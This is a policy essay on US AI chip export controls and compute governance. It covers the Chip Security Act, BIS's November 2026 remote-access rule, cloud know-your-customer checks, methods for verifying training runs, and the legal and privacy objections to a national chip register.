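Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill is too weak because the committee's version calls for "periodic" site audits. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment off the site. The June text uses the same word but does not prevent Commerce from requiring unannounced visits. The department should write this requirement into its rules, because the sampling formula makes audits seem more reliable than they are if owners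 can prepare for them. The problem also affects only companies that choose audits, since Commerce could require delay tests instead.

Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. The August 2025 draft already allowed one year, and the association objected seven months later, in March 2026, so the timing neither confirms nor refutes this. Commerce could act before the deadlines expire. The stock of chips is growing fast, and chips exported in the meantime would have no mechanism unless Nvidia or another designer added one voluntarily.

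### The bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 9 December 2026, but it was close. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the Act and two other chip bills to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Senate Democrats blocked that version over President Trump's war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House vote mostly followed party lines and had little to do with chips.

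The bill gained support in the autumn, after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three chip bills in the final defence package. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker who had to consent.

The negotiated text, Rogers's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, says the package includes the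 Chip Security Act. The details may differ from the June amendment, because negotiators changed at least one of the other chip bills. The package would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for using AI chips remotely, which a location test cannot detect.

The House Rules Committee was due to consider the package on 9 December, and the full House could vote later that week. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably become law. If it does so this month and the final text keeps the June deadlines, Commerce's first report to Congress will be due in July 2027, its draft rules in September and its final rule by December.

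## Licensing data centres and recording who uses the chips

A chip register can correctly list a chip's owner and location while the chip is being used by a company that could not have bought it. To find out who uses the chip, a government has to ask the data centre about its customers. It can also require a licence before the data centre serves some of them.

### Four parties to one cluster

Suppose a finance company in Singapore buys 4,000 H100s and leases them to a neocloud, which runs them in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The neocloud rents the whole cluster to a small software company in Singapore that is owned by an AI developer in Hangzhou. The developer's engineers log in from China and train a model.

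| Party | Role | What it knows about the use | Place in an ownership register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance company | Owner | That the lease payments arrive | Owner of 4,000 chips |
| Neocloud | Operator | Who signed the contract, how many chips are running and for how long | At most, operator of the site |
| Software company | Tenant | Who controls it and who logs in | None |
| AI developer | End user | What the chips compute | None |

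An inspector who visits Johor will count 4,000 chips, and a delay test will confirm that they are in Malaysia, but neither check will show that someone in Hangzhou is using them.

Under US export rules, the "end user" is normally whoever receives and uses the exported item, which for a rented server usually means the cloud company. The optional record in the Chip Security Act, which may list each chip's "current end-user", could therefore name only the cloud company, not the customer renting the chip.

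The example resembles real cases. US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company with the missing GPUs, of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh adds that this was mostly a system the US government had chosen.

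The law supports Parekh on this point. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. Wiley's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, US export controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a customer that could not lawfully receive them. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

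### How a US export licence works

Under US export controls, the government licenses transactions. The exporter applies to BIS and names the buyer, any intermediaries, the final recipient, the chips and their intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the agencies normally have to decide or escalate the case within 90 days. Depending on the destination, they presume refusal, presume approval or judge each case separately.

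A licence can come with conditions, such as limits on resale, security requirements or regular reports, and the exporter must tell the recipient about those that apply to it. This lets BIS influence a company abroad that it does not regulate directly. Its main sanctions are to prosecute and to refuse future shipments, but a recipient that wants no more chips has less reason to fear a refusal.

Two kinds of rule decide whether a shipment needs a licence. A destination rule depends on where the chip is going or where the buyer has its headquarters. An end-use rule depends on what the exporter knows about the intended use, and can require a licence even where the destination alone would not. Knowledge includes being aware that a restricted use is highly probable, so an exporter that ignores obvious warnings can still break the law.

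Rules based on where a buyer is headquartered depend on the exporter knowing who controls the buyer. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is based in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for the previous 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

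### Approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

Licensing each shipment separately is slow when a cloud company wants chips every month. In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which approves whole data centres. An operator would tell BIS about its customers, its physical and computer security and its ties to countries of concern, and accept inspections. Once BIS had approved a site, exporters could ship chips there without a new licence each time.

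Three months later BIS tried to extend this approach worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and set out who could avoid the requirement or get a licence easily. It was one of a series of export rules that BIS issued in the last weeks of the Biden administration, a period that Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) covers.

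- Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally ship chips among those countries without a licence.
- China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained subject to a presumption of refusal.
- Most other countries got a quota. Ordinary licences could bring in up to 790 million TPP per country from 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.
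- A buyer in one of the quota countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the quota and without a licence.
- Large cloud companies could apply for approved status and build beyond the quota. An approved US company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one quota country.

To apply these limits, BIS would have had to keep a running total of computing power by country, by buyer and by approved company. This would have come closer than anything before it to worldwide chip accounting, though it would have counted exports rather than individual chips and excluded chips that stayed in the United States. The allowance for small buyers was a weak point, because ten front companies could each have received 1,700 H100s a year unless someone noticed that the same person controlled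 them.

Industry and several US partners protested against the rule, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, during which exporters could not be sure which provisions still mattered, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

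### The rule of November 2026

The replacement is narrower and targets diversion through particular countries and remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, so companies had to obey it before they could comment. They can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI, under an executive order.) BIS therefore has to enforce a complicated regulation that other parts of the government drafted.

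| | Five-country licence | Remote-access licence (section 744.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Chips going to, or changing hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Chips for overseas data centres anywhere |
| Trigger | Destination | Knowledge that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries |
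| Main exclusion | Buyers with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the exporter reports | Commercial recommender systems |
| Time to adjust | Until 21 December 2026 for some shipments already on their way | Until 17 February 2027 for existing services |

The first licence is a response to the smuggling cases of 2024 and 2025, many of which ran through Southeast Asia. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own purchases.

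Because US-headquartered companies are excluded, Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not have to apply for a licence whenever they expand in Singapore or São Paulo. In return, whoever exports or transfers the chips must report to BIS. If the reports give quantities and addresses, BIS will be building part of a chip register for these five countries, but it will cover only the owners least likely to smuggle.

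The second licence is the larger change. An exporter needs it if it knows that a data centre will give the listed companies "direct or indirect" access above the limit. BIS will judge applications case by case. The legal duty applies to supplying the chips, though news stories often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the analysis firm's work, uses those words. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without completely reversing it.

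#### How much computing power the limit allows

A tenant crosses the limit with 758 H100s, or with fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. At the release price, 758 H100s cost about $26 million.

The limit is low compared with what leading AI developers use. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 758 of them would perform in a year:

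758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

This is just under 10^25, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Reaching 10^26, the Biden administration's threshold for reporting new models, would take more than ten years. A tenant just below the limit could therefore train a reasonably capable model, but not one of the largest.

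The 4,000 H100s in Johor total 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because it also applies to "linked data centres", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one facility. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether those sites count as linked and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

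A tenant could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each rental would be about 11 million TPP, and no operator would know about the others. If the tenant's own software joined the ten clusters for one training run, they might well count as linked, but somebody would have to discover this. Slow connections between the sites would make training harder, though running a finished model on ten separate clusters is easy.

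#### When a customer changes but the chips do not

Suppose the neocloud had first rented its cluster to a Malaysian bank, and the software company took it over in 2027. The chips would stay in their racks, but the new use would still need a licence. US export rules already count a change of use or user within one foreign country as a transfer, and the November rule extends this to tenants. The owner, the operator or anyone else making the transfer can be required to get the licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

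Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the controls either. Export rules often exempt foreign goods with only a small share of US content, but that exemption does not apply here.

Companies that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence to continue. If they carry on without one after 17 February 2027, they "face future export restrictions". These could be worse for a neocloud than a fine, because a neocloud needs a steady supply of new chips. The neocloud in Johor now has to choose between keeping its largest customer and buying more chips from its supplier.

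The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. BIS considers them less dangerous than training advanced models. But the same chips can do both jobs, and some Chinese companies that run enormous recommender systems also train large AI models. An operator that relies on the exemption has to find out what its tenant is doing with the chips, and current methods are not good at that.

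### The response from industry and analysts

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026).

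Some sellers are much stricter than the law requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that they will not supply GPUs to a neocloud if any of its capacity goes to Chinese companies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a much looser condition from before the rule came out, when Nvidia reportedly asked foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A seller that cannot see inside a data centre has good reason to prefer a total ban, because checking that a customer stays below 12,000,000 TPP is harder than checking that it has no Chinese customers. As a result, Chinese firms with small, lawful needs lose their suppliers.

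The analysis firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, a figure AIAIAI.FYI repeats. Not all of this is a loss, because a delayed contract may still go ahead with a licence or another tenant. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to do more training at home and to use overseas data centres for running finished models. That would only partly meet the government's aim, because training at home would take up scarce chips but also move the work where US inspectors cannot visit.

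Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, objects in *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five. It also asks how much BIS could have achieved by enforcing the old rules better. The choice is at least consistent with the known routes through Malaysia and Singapore, but the public case for Brazil is weak. The criticism about enforcement is stronger, because BIS already struggles to visit sites and will now have to judge the customer lists of data centres around the world. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Licensing data centres in other countries does not address those chips.

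The lawyers object mainly to the rule's statements about whether earlier data centres with Chinese tenants were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Companies had relied on BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014. A neocloud that applies for a licence must now describe a service that BIS may consider to have been illegal from the start. BIS could promise, as Congress did for gun owners in 1968, not to use an application as evidence about services that began before the rule.

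Section 744.24 covers chips in overseas data centres, so it doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would make clear that US export law can apply to some of these rentals. It passed the House in January 2026 and has Senate sponsors from both parties. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* predicts it will bring stricter customer checks for cloud companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned, when lawmakers introduced an earlier version, that such laws would probably also limit AI development in the United States. The pending defence package would put a licence requirement for some remote use into statute, so a later administration could not simply rescind it.

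### Large clusters inside the United States

For a little over a year, the United States required domestic owners to report their largest computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make any company that acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster report the cluster's location and computing power. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

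Until Commerce could write a better definition, the order covered clusters in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. The order did not specify what kind of operation to count. Reaching this capacity takes about 50,000 H100s if 8-bit operations are counted, or about 100,000 if 16-bit operations are. BIS's limit for remote access is about 67 times lower than the smaller of these figures, because it is meant to catch restricted customers rather than very large ones.

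In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file them. The system cost little to run, but it only required companies to notify the government, and the public never saw the results. Every smuggler and nearly every neocloud would have fallen below the reporting threshold, but officials would have learned where the most powerful training clusters were.

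President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished its rule. No federal duty to report domestic clusters is known to have replaced it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Neither law requires data-centre owners to report how many chips they have. Locating the largest American clusters now depends mostly on company announcements, building permits and satellite images.

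Executive Order 14110 also called for know-your-customer checks at cloud companies. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required US providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and to establish who really owned the account. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Cloud companies complained about the cost and the risk of losing customers to foreign rivals. Commerce had not finished this rule either when Trump revoked the order.

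### The pseudoephedrine logbook

For twenty years, shops in the United States have kept a similar record of people who buy cold tablets containing pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also an ingredient of methamphetamine. In the early 2000s, thousands of people were making the drug at home. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 moved the tablets behind the counter, and buyers must now show photo identification and sign a logbook. The shop records the product, quantity, name, address, date and time, and keeps each entry for two years.

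The Act bars a shop from selling anyone more than 3.6 grams a day and bars the customer from buying more than 9 grams in 30 days, equal to 366 ordinary tablets. The monthly limit was almost impossible to enforce with paper logs, because each shop could see only its own sales. Many states therefore adopted the National Precursor Log Exchange, an electronic system funded by drug manufacturers. It adds up a customer's purchases across participating shops and immediately alerts the cashier to refuse a sale that would exceed the limit.

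GAO examined the results in *Drug Control* (2013). Police reported about 24,000 laboratories, dump sites and similar incidents in 2004, when states were beginning to restrict sales, and fewer than 7,000 in 2007. The number rose again to more than 15,000 in 2010. Cooks had learned a simpler method that needed only a bottle and a small amount of pseudoephedrine. They also recruited friends to buy tablets or used false papers, a practice known as smurfing. GAO concluded that electronic logs helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories.

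In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared states before and after they restricted sales of pseudoephedrine. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent but found little sign that people used less of the drug. Mexican producers supplied the market instead. When Mexico banned most uses of pseudoephedrine in 2008, these producers switched to a process that did not need it. American home laboratories became rare during the 2010s, largely because imported methamphetamine was cheap and pure. Deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from under 2,000 in 2010 to more than 32,000 in 2021.

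The law still did some good, since a home laboratory can burn down a house or poison the children in it. But it reduced home production more than it reduced the supply of methamphetamine. Restrictions on rented chips may similarly move some Chinese training runs from Malaysia to China, where companies would use Huawei chips or smuggled ones. The substitutes for rented chips are much worse than those for pseudoephedrine were, however. China can't yet make enough advanced chips to replace everything its companies rent abroad, so moving the work home leaves them with less computing power.

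An electronic log like the pharmacies' would also suit cloud companies, since it would catch a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten companies. Each company could send a shared system the identity of a large customer's ultimate parent and the amount of computing power rented, and receive a warning if the parent's total across all companies passed the limit. It would not have to disclose prices or what the customer was doing. Because a front company is easier to create than a false driving licence, the system would need a reliable way to identify parent companies.

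### What to record about use

A record of use could include the customer's identity, the amount of computing, the declared purpose and proof of what the chips computed. The table lists these by how useful each would be now, given how well anyone can check it.

| Item | Who has the information | What a check can establish today | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Operator, from contracts, payments and log-ins | Usually the company, often its parent | Front companies |
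| Amount of computing | Operator, from billing and power data | Chip-hours, with good accuracy | Splitting rentals, or an operator that lies |
| Declared purpose | Tenant | Broad type of work, in some cases | A false or vague declaration |
| Proof of the computation | Tenant, with help from the hardware | Small or cooperative cases | Leaving some work out |

The first thing to record is who the customer is, because export rules depend on it and cloud companies can already collect most of the information needed. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checks modelled on banking but limited to customers renting enough computing power to train an advanced model, which would exempt students and small businesses. In the Johor case, the software company's registration certificate would be no use. The neocloud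 would have to ask who owns the company, who pays its bills and where its engineers log in from, and treat a $100 million contract with a small firm as a warning sign. Banks have run such checks for decades and criminals still launder money through them, so the checks will catch careless front companies more often than careful ones.

The amount of computing is easier to verify than identity because the operator meters it to send a bill. It also lets a regulator rule things out without knowing anything about the software. Suppose the tenant in Johor rents its 4,000 H100s for 90 days. Even if every chip ran at its theoretical 16-bit maximum without pausing, the total would be:

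4,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

With 8-bit operations the ceiling doubles to about 6 × 10^25, so the tenant cannot have completed a run of 10^26 operations there in that time. An operator colluding with its customer could understate the hours, but the site's electricity use would provide a rough check.

A declared purpose is easy to collect, and investigators can later hold the customer to it, but on its own it proves almost nothing about how the customer uses the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers can often distinguish training from running a finished model by looking at network traffic and how steadily the chips work, without reading the customer's data. A customer who wants to hide the difference can add traffic or break the work into pieces. These patterns also don't show whether a model is for forecasting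 weather or designing weapons.

### Proving what the chips computed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes the best-known early scheme for checking a training run. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. The scheme was meant for use once states had agreed on limits for training, and it has four steps.

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns.
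2. The developer keeps the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from different moments.
3. Inspectors pick a random sample of chips and read the stored fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which training run each fingerprint came from. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run on computers that both sides trust and see whether they get the same weights.

A developer that had trained a forbidden model would have fingerprints it couldn't explain. Inspectors would have to examine only a small share of the chips, for the same statistical reason that a few hundred checks reveal missing chips. But the system would need firmware that no developer can bypass, and inspectors would already have to know where the chips are, which a chip register would record.

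Training has also changed since 2023. Leading developers now spend a great deal of computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Most of this work looks like ordinary use of a finished model and doesn't change the weights, so a fingerprint of the weights would provide little information about it.

Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and over thousands of steps the small errors grow until two honest runs give different results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that the trainer can record its rounding decisions and let the checker copy them. They got identical results on three kinds of Nvidia GPU, but the largest model they tested was GPT-2, with 117 million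 parameters, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

A purely mathematical proof would avoid repeating the training and could keep the data secret. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). It took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network of 10 million parameters, though anyone could then check the proof in a fraction of a second. If proving takes anywhere near that long, the method is far too slow for a large training run.

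Methods for checking the use of a finished model are more advanced. TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, stores a compact trace of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Someone with the same model can later confirm that a rented machine used that model and not a cheaper one. In the company's tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. In 2025 Prime Intellect used it to check work done on strangers' computers while training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning.

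These methods confirm that a declared calculation took place, but a regulator mostly wants to know whether the chips also ran anything undeclared. It can get closer to an answer by accounting for the chips' time. The 4,000 chips in Johor provide 8.64 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the tenant can prove what it did with 7 million of them, 1.64 million remain unexplained. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in those hours, around seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Repairs and idle machines will explain some of the missing time, so the regulator would have to decide how much unexplained time to tolerate.

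*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, examines how rival states might check each other's large-scale AI work. It proposes six overlapping approaches, so that a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. The paper describes the combination as promising but cautions that, at the time of writing, much of the technology did not exist or had not faced a serious attack.

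Governments can enforce most of the November rule without better ways to check what chips are used for, because most of the rule depends on who the customer is and how much it rents. Only the recommender exemption depends on purpose. Until better methods are ready, BIS could require any tenant that claims the exemption to use a separate cluster, let an auditor inspect its software and report its chip-hours. These requirements would inconvenience a company that only wants to recommend videos, but it could tolerate them.

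## Whether a chip register would be lawful, safe and worth its cost

Officials would learn a great deal from records of chips, sales and tenants about companies, most of which have done nothing wrong. Opponents can argue that a register would give the state too much power, invade privacy, leak, cost more than it is worth, and push buyers towards chips it does not cover. Each argument rests on several premises, some much weaker than others.

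### A list that a later government could use

The argument about state power has four premises:

1. A list of owners makes it easier to seize chips or put pressure on the people who have them.
2. Some later government will want to do this.
3. Without the list, that government would struggle to find the chips.
4. Control of the chips would give it control over what people can say or do.

The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), a report that the agency marked as unevaluated, describes a decree in communist Romania that ordered owners to register typewriters and duplicating machines with the militia (the police). According to the report, the authorities wanted to keep the machines from people they did not trust, and hoped that registration followed by confiscation would stop clandestine leaflets.

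Nicolae Ceaușescu's government tightened Romania's typewriter controls in 1983. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported that a new decree took effect on 28 April, with the stated purpose of stopping people from typing anti-Communist leaflets. The interior ministry's rules, dated 11 May, look uncomfortably like the designs for a chip register. Organisations had 90 days to register the typewriters they already owned. When one organisation transferred a machine to another, both had to report it within five days. They had to report a lost machine within 24 hours. When they scrapped one, a militia delegate attended and took away the type bars. Every year they filed a printed sample of each typewriter's characters, which could link a leaflet to the machine that produced it.

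Câmpeanu's *Birth and Death in Romania* (1986), which had to appear without his name, reported that private owners had to present their typewriters at the police station each year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. The Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) adds that they had to explain why they needed a typewriter. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine, said that police refused permits to people they regarded as enemies of the regime and confiscated their machines. The magazine was fiercely hostile to Ceaușescu, but its claim fits the purpose that the CIA had described 33 years earlier.

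Romania's typewriter register therefore supports the premises that a list helps with seizure and that some governments want one for that reason. It is less clear how much the register achieved on its own. Radio Romania International says that underground publishing was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries because its political police were the most repressive, and typewriter registration was only one of their tools.

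The objection still applies if a chip register lists companies and not people, because the Romanian rules covered organisations too, and a newspaper or a publisher is usually a company. It is weaker for the largest owners of chips, which governments can already find. A president who wanted to put pressure on Google or Microsoft would not need a register to learn where their data centres are, because satellite images and building permits show many of them. The state is much more likely to need a list to find a few dozen chips in the back room of a university, a small newspaper or a campaign group.

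A chip also leaves no recognisable mark on the text that a model writes. The closest equivalent to the typing samples Romania collected would be a record of what each customer renting chips computes, which deserves far more suspicion than a list of owners. Romanians also needed the militia's approval to buy a typewriter, whereas registration alone does not let an official refuse anyone a chip. Officials could still gain that power, since registers have often expanded and Convergence Analysis expects a chip register to make later restrictions, such as limits on a company's computing power, more feasible.

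*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing limits on regulators' powers into the statute. The law could specify which companies regulators may question and what they may ask, and could provide for judicial review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports. These safeguards work against an overreaching agency in a country with independent courts, but they would not have restrained Ceaușescu. The only protection against a government like his is to keep some information out of the register, which is a strong reason to exempt small owners and to delete entries for chips no longer in use.

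### What US law lets a government demand

The privacy objection to a register is that it forces companies and people to hand over private records without a warrant, and then lets inspectors onto their premises to check them. US law treats the records and the inspections differently.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep copies of customers' cheques and report large cash transactions, for which the Treasury set a threshold of $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld these duties in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974). The majority reasoned that making a bank keep a record is not a search, because officials still need legal process to see it, and that companies have no unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret. Customers who objected to the cash reports lost on a narrower ground, because none had shown that a bank would have to report their transactions. Two justices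 in the majority warned that much wider reporting would trouble them, because a person's payments can reveal their activities, associations and beliefs.

Congress could very likely require firms to register chips and report sales, because a list of serial numbers, addresses and parent companies reveals much less about anyone's beliefs than a bank statement does.

Inspection is harder to justify legally. In 1982 police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They ran identification numbers from the yard through a computer and found stolen vehicles. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court allowed the search because car dismantling was a closely regulated industry. Inspectors in such an industry don't need a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in regulating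 it, the inspections need to be unannounced to work, and the statute limits their time, place and scope. Reading serial numbers from GPUs in a data centre would be nearly the same kind of inspection.

AI chips may not count as a closely regulated industry. Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) concerned a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, with up to six months in jail for refusing. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because a hotel had no chance to object to a neutral official before complying. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the registers.

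A court might accept AI chips as a fifth such industry, given how heavily the government regulates their export, but Congress should not depend on it. Surprise visits would still be possible if a court refused. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), a case about workplace safety, the Supreme Court said that an inspector could get a warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if a neutral plan had picked the site. A random draw from the chip register should qualify as such a plan, and inspectors need random samples for statistical reasons too.

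The privacy argument is much stronger for someone who keeps chips at home. Courts protect homes more strictly than business premises, and individuals can refuse to file an entry that would incriminate them, as Haynes did with his gun. Including hobbyists in the register would add chips that hardly matter and provoke lawsuits the government might lose.

The Fourth Amendment probably gives cloud tenants partial protection. In United States v. Miller (1976) the Supreme Court held that a customer had no protected privacy interest in a bank's records of his account. By that reasoning, the government could require a cloud company to report who rents its chips and how many. But in Carpenter v. United States (2018) the Court refused to apply the same rule to a week or more of a mobile phone's location history, because such records expose so much of a person's life. A tenant's code, data and conversations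 with a model reveal far more than its bill does, and officials would probably need a warrant to read them. Many of the foreign companies targeted by export controls probably cannot invoke the Fourth Amendment, since they have little connection to the United States.

Outside the United States, the most contentious part of a register could be the names of the people who control each company. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a rule giving the general public access to registers of companies' real owners. It called public access a serious interference with private life, but left the authorities' access in place. In the United States, a law passed in 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all US-formed companies, citing the burden on business, so a chip agency would probably have to collect this information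 itself.

### What a leak would reveal

Critics who object on security grounds argue that a register would gather valuable information in one place, that such collections leak, and that a leak would do serious harm.

Registers of gun owners have leaked. In June 2022 California's Department of Justice launched a public website of firearms statistics that exposed the records of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. The records included names, addresses and dates of birth, and were online for roughly 12 hours. Outside investigators counted 2,734 downloads from 507 IP addresses. They blamed poor training and oversight and found no evidence that anyone had exposed the records on purpose.

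Leaving the records with sellers would not remove the danger. In 2021 thieves took the details of about 111,000 customers from Guntrader, a British website for buying and selling guns, and somebody later circulated them in a form that mapped customers' homes. Lawful disclosure can have much the same result. In December 2012 The Journal News, a newspaper in New York's suburbs, used public records to publish an interactive map of local handgun-permit holders. Within weeks the state changed the law to let holders ask to keep their details private.

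The harm from these leaks is harder to measure than their size. In *Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (2022), Acquisti and Tucker studied what happened after a Memphis newspaper put a searchable database of carry-permit holders online. Burglaries fell in the postal districts with more permit holders and rose in those with fewer, which suggests that burglars avoided armed households. Chip owners could not expect the same effect, because learning that a warehouse has 400 H100s, worth $13.6 million at their release price, would give a thief no reason to avoid it.

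A foreign military or intelligence service would also want such a list, and competitors could use it to work out when a company was about to train a larger model. An essay in Tech Policy Press warns that location features built into chips could give attackers a way in and might reveal sensitive sites instead of protecting them. The warning applies mainly to chips that report their own position. The essay instead recommends monitoring who acquires high-end chips and how they use them, and watching resellers more closely. A register of owners would do much of this monitoring.

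The best reply to the premise about harm is that much of the information is already public or collected in one place. Anyone can look up estimates of the largest data centres' computing power, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool gathers location data on many customers' chips. But outsiders do not know exactly how many chips each site has, which customers use them or which small companies keep them in unmarked buildings. A single national list of these details would be more useful to a spy than the separate files of a few hundred companies.

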